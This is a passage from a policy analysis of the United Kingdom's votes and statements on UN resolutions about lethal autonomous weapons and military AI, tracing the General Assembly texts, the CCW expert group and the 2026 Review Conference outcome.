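In the same session, the First Committee approved draft L.43, on artificial intelligence in the military domain, by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. UN Press names the eight states that voted against or abstained, and the UK is not one of them, so it almost certainly voted in favour. The plenary later adopted the text by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. The Assembly used the resolution to encourage voluntary cooperation with developing countries and to ask the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, "with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That exclusion largely avoids the question of whether New York or Geneva is the right forum. Military AI also includes software for logistics, intelligence analysis and planning, much of which is not a weapon and falls outside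 the GGE's mandate, so a state could support discussing it in New York without taking anything away from the talks in Geneva.

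## The resolutions of 2025 and 2026 and the Geneva Review Conference

Unlike the second draft, Austria's third, L.41, scheduled no new consultations in New York. Instead, it had the Assembly tell the CCW parties where their own work in Geneva should lead. The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it as Resolution 80/57 on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. The UK voted in favour and this time also explained its position, speaking for itself and 14 other states.

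### A request to the CCW parties

In operative paragraph 3, the key provision, the Assembly calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing "the set of elements for an instrument" that the GGE was developing, "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

Most of this paragraph fits the UK's stated position, since it leaves the work with the CCW parties, accepts the GGE's mandate and creates no second forum. The last phrase is harder to reconcile with that position. The 2023 mandate asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and did not mention negotiations, so a government could help draft elements for years while believing that existing law was enough. If the elements are meant for a negotiation, a government that sees "no gap" in the law will eventually have to say what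 it is willing to negotiate.

The pressure is mild, though. The paragraph sets no date, and an "instrument" could still be a political declaration. The Assembly again noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but added his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". On talks outside the CCW, it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or in what form. Stop Killer Robots called the text "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it did not call for urgent treaty negotiations. The campaign lists 31 sponsors, including Austria but not the UK.

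Members voted separately on eleven paragraphs. The table gives Reaching Critical Will's vote counts for four of them and for the whole text, in the order yes-no-abstain.

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 2 | Human rights law applies | 140-0-9 | 147-0-9 |
| Preambular 12 | New York consultations of 2025 | 137-1-15 | 141-1-15 |
| Operative 3 | Elements, "with a view to future negotiation" | 135-5-13 | 138-5-14 |
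| Operative 4 | Agenda item for 2026 | 140-4-8 | 145-4-8 |
| Whole text | | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |

Operative paragraph 3 received more votes against than any other paragraph. These totals do not identify countries, so they do not show how the UK voted. The UK seems very unlikely to have voted against the paragraph, because it had told the committee that it supported the call on the GGE to finish its work. It may have abstained, but the 15 states for which it spoke cannot all have done so, since only 13 states abstained in committee and 14 in the plenary.

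Votes against the whole text in the plenary rose from 3 in 2024 to 6, while abstentions fell from 15 to 7. The share of participating states that voted yes rose from 90.2 to 92.7 per cent.

### A statement for fifteen states

The UK spoke on 4 November. The committee had expected to vote on L.41 that day, but the chair postponed the vote without giving a reason. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the British delegate spoke for the UK, Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, South Korea, Sweden and Türkiye.

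The group thanked Austria for its "constructive engagement" and welcomed the call for the GGE to complete its work. It also set two conditions for later talks on an instrument: states must hold them "within the framework of the CCW", and they must not decide in advance what kind of agreement will result.

The condition about the forum goes further than L.41, which asks the CCW parties to prepare for negotiations but does not limit negotiations to the CCW. The condition about the outcome restores wording that operative paragraph 3 leaves out. The British delegate read the core of the GGE's mandate aloud, including the words "without prejudging its nature" and the reference to "other possible measures" besides an instrument.

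Russia spoke next and complained that the sponsors had cited only the parts of the mandate that served their interests. It accused them of trying to revise the mandate and prejudge its result. The UK had also noticed the selective citation. Russia responded by opposing the resolution, whereas the UK put its own reading on record and voted yes.

The explanation therefore works rather like a reservation to a treaty. If another government claims that the UK has voted for treaty negotiations, British diplomats can point to the statement of 4 November. But the statement also has a drawback for the UK, because it treats negotiations as something that may happen and does not repeat the argument that existing law leaves no gap to fill. The group may not have agreed on that argument, because Bulgaria, Finland and Sweden had already said they were ready to negotiate.

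The UK insists that negotiations must not prejudge their outcome. According to its statement, it wants a result that "can achieve universal acceptance by states", and a commitment to a treaty at the outset would probably drive some military powers away. But on these terms a government can take part indefinitely without ever conceding that the result should be binding. Supporters of a treaty could fairly reply that the GGE had already spent two years working on that basis.

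The statement contains no complaint about the New York consultations or the new agenda item. The UK's only request to states outside the CCW was that they join the convention, or at least attend the GGE's two remaining formal sessions as observers. The UK called those sessions a "historic opportunity" to reach consensus in 2026. Two weeks earlier, in a statement to the committee on 23 October, the United Kingdom (2025) had listed the GGE's "significant progress" among a few recent developments that had encouraged it.

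### The United States changes its vote

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. On 4 November 2025, two days before the vote on L.41, it told the committee that it did not support the text and had "voted against it". The delegate was evidently reading a statement written for a vote that the chair had postponed, but the statement leaves little doubt that the United States opposed L.41.

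The United States gave three reasons, according to the United Nations transcript:

- The language of preambular paragraph 7 and operative paragraph 3 did not reflect what states had agreed in the CCW.
- The resolution endorsed the New York consultations, which "were not helpful".
- The Assembly would take the subject up again in 2026, while the CCW process was still under way and before anyone knew the result of the Review Conference.

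The United States still said it strongly supported the GGE. It had worried about a rival to the CCW before, when its diplomats voted yes in 2023 but warned of a "parallel process". But L.41 was less of a rival than the 2024 resolution, and the United States had supported the paragraphs of that resolution that convened the New York talks.

The change followed a change of administration in Washington and extended beyond autonomous weapons. In the same speech, the delegate said that the United States had voted against the annual resolution on the Convention on Cluster Munitions after years of abstaining. The American vote on L.41 therefore probably reflects both its particular wording and a lower general tolerance for Assembly texts with unwelcome passages.

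The UK did not follow the United States, although the two governments make the same legal argument against a treaty and in 2025 co-sponsored a new version of their draft articles on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists eleven sponsors, of which Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were new. Every sponsor except the United States was in the group for which the UK spoke on 4 November, so the American change of course did not split the others.

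The UK's vote for L.41 shows that its objection to a treaty does not oblige it to oppose every Assembly resolution that mentions negotiations. It also shows that the UK does not simply copy American votes on this subject. The vote is limited evidence of British independence, though, because siding with nine close partners and most of the world is not especially risky, and the UK may have thought that its caveats protected it as well as a vote against would have.

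### The states that were ready to negotiate

Forty-two states told the GGE two months before the vote on L.41 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement in November as a working paper on behalf of two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, and 42 CCW parties, which did not include the UK.

In the paper, the 44 states called the rolling text "a work in progress" but a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. They supported its "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. They also saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase close to the "context-appropriate human involvement" that the UK Ministry of Defence had used in 2022. They expected to settle most remaining differences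 before the mandate ended and to leave the rest to the negotiators.

The working paper nearly meets both conditions that the UK set in New York. The signatories wanted to negotiate "within the CCW", and they wrote of "an instrument" without calling it legally binding. Bulgaria, Finland and Sweden signed the paper and also joined the British statement.

The UK's own working paper, dated five days before the joint one, may explain why the UK did not join the latter. It praised the rolling text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", rather than for negotiations. It emphasised two large open questions, how to characterise LAWS and how humanitarian law applies to them. A government that thinks a definition may become the starting point for a ban has reason to settle the definition before negotiating. On this reading, the UK was not ready to negotiate on that text in 2025, but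 was not refusing to negotiate at all.

That explanation became weaker in September 2026, when the GGE adopted its report by consensus with an agreed characterisation of LAWS. The UK still did not join the Irish-led call for negotiations that October. But that call was for a protocol, which is a treaty, so it did not meet the UK's condition that states leave the nature of the outcome open. The UK's absence from the 2025 paper is more revealing, because its request was more modest.

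Support for negotiations grew from 46 states by the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these 76, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument, which again suggests that a state could endorse negotiations without committing itself to a treaty.

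According to Automated Decision Research, the UK was among the 26 states that spoke most often in the formal discussions of the GGE's March 2026 session, with at least five interventions. Of those 26 states, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. They were much more evenly divided than the UN membership as a whole, which helps explain why progress in Geneva looked slower than the General Assembly vote totals would suggest.

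### Military AI and nuclear command

The UK's votes on two other drafts in 2025 show the limits of its support for UN work on military AI. It voted for Resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced as L.46 and which the committee approved by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all UN members, industry, academics and campaigners. The Dutch delegate described a gradual process that did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to the United Nations' transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia objected that the exchanges might only repeat well-known positions, as it thought the New York consultations on autonomous weapons had done. The UK voted against draft L.56, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control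 and communication systems of nuclear weapons, which the plenary adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. This vote probably had more to do with nuclear deterrence than with any view about AI. Reaching Critical Will records that the UK, France and the United States demanded recorded votes on a series of other nuclear drafts in the same session, including one on reducing nuclear danger.

### The resolution of 2026

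Resolution 80/57 had put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, so the First Committee returned to it that autumn, after the GGE's final report and before the Review Conference. The United States had objected to this timing a year earlier. The GGE's report had raised expectations, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

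In the committee, 163 states supported the new resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. The total does not show how the UK voted. A fourth UK vote in favour would be unsurprising after its 2025 statement, but its response would have depended on the wording, especially on whether the Assembly went further than "a view to future negotiation".

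The plenary took up each of the three earlier drafts in December, and until it votes on this one the text remains a draft.

### Two more years in Geneva

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, and the CCW parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference (16–21 November) whether and how the work would continue. In a video message to the parties, António Guterres called for talks on a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of such an instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

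The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force undecided. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia seems to have influenced the final text most. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakness of the agreement to Russian opposition, which is consistent with Løvold's account of how Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of the final report.

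In December 2025, 164 states voted in the General Assembly for a text that looked ahead to "future negotiation" by the CCW parties. Eleven months later in Geneva, the parties could not use the word "negotiation" in their own decision, because they needed consensus and at least one of them refused. The UK, which had voted for the General Assembly text, did not block the decision that left the word out.

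On paper, the UK got what it had asked for at the preparatory committee in September, a new mandate that could command broad support. Every party accepted the mandate, which keeps the work in the CCW and leaves the nature of the instrument open, as the 15-state statement had demanded. The UK had not called for a binding text, but its stated condition was that states should leave the question open, whereas the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures outright. In practice the two positions led to the same result, and the UK could obtain what it had asked for while other states objected.

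Critics saw the outcome as a failure. Deen's headline calls it a "dead end". *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), from the British charity Action on Armed Violence, makes a similar judgement and stresses that 13 years of UN talks have not produced binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) calls the agreement "watered-down".

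The experts' previous mandate was to produce elements of an instrument. Their new one is to develop the instrument itself, with 2028 as the target, so "dead end" is too strong a description of the CCW process. Defenders of the CCW can also point out that the United States and Russia accepted this decision after opposing the Assembly's resolution a year earlier, and that a treaty negotiated without them would lack their consent from the start.

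But the critics are right that the central question, whether the instrument will be binding, is no closer to an answer. In 2023 the parties agreed not to prejudge it, and in 2026 they postponed it again, although the experts had by then agreed on a characterisation of the weapons and on requirements for human control. The remaining disagreement is increasingly about whether governments want to be bound rather than about technical matters that experts can resolve. Another two years of drafting will not settle it unless some governments change their minds. The UK's terms of November 2025 allow it to take part in all of this work without saying whether it would accept a binding text.
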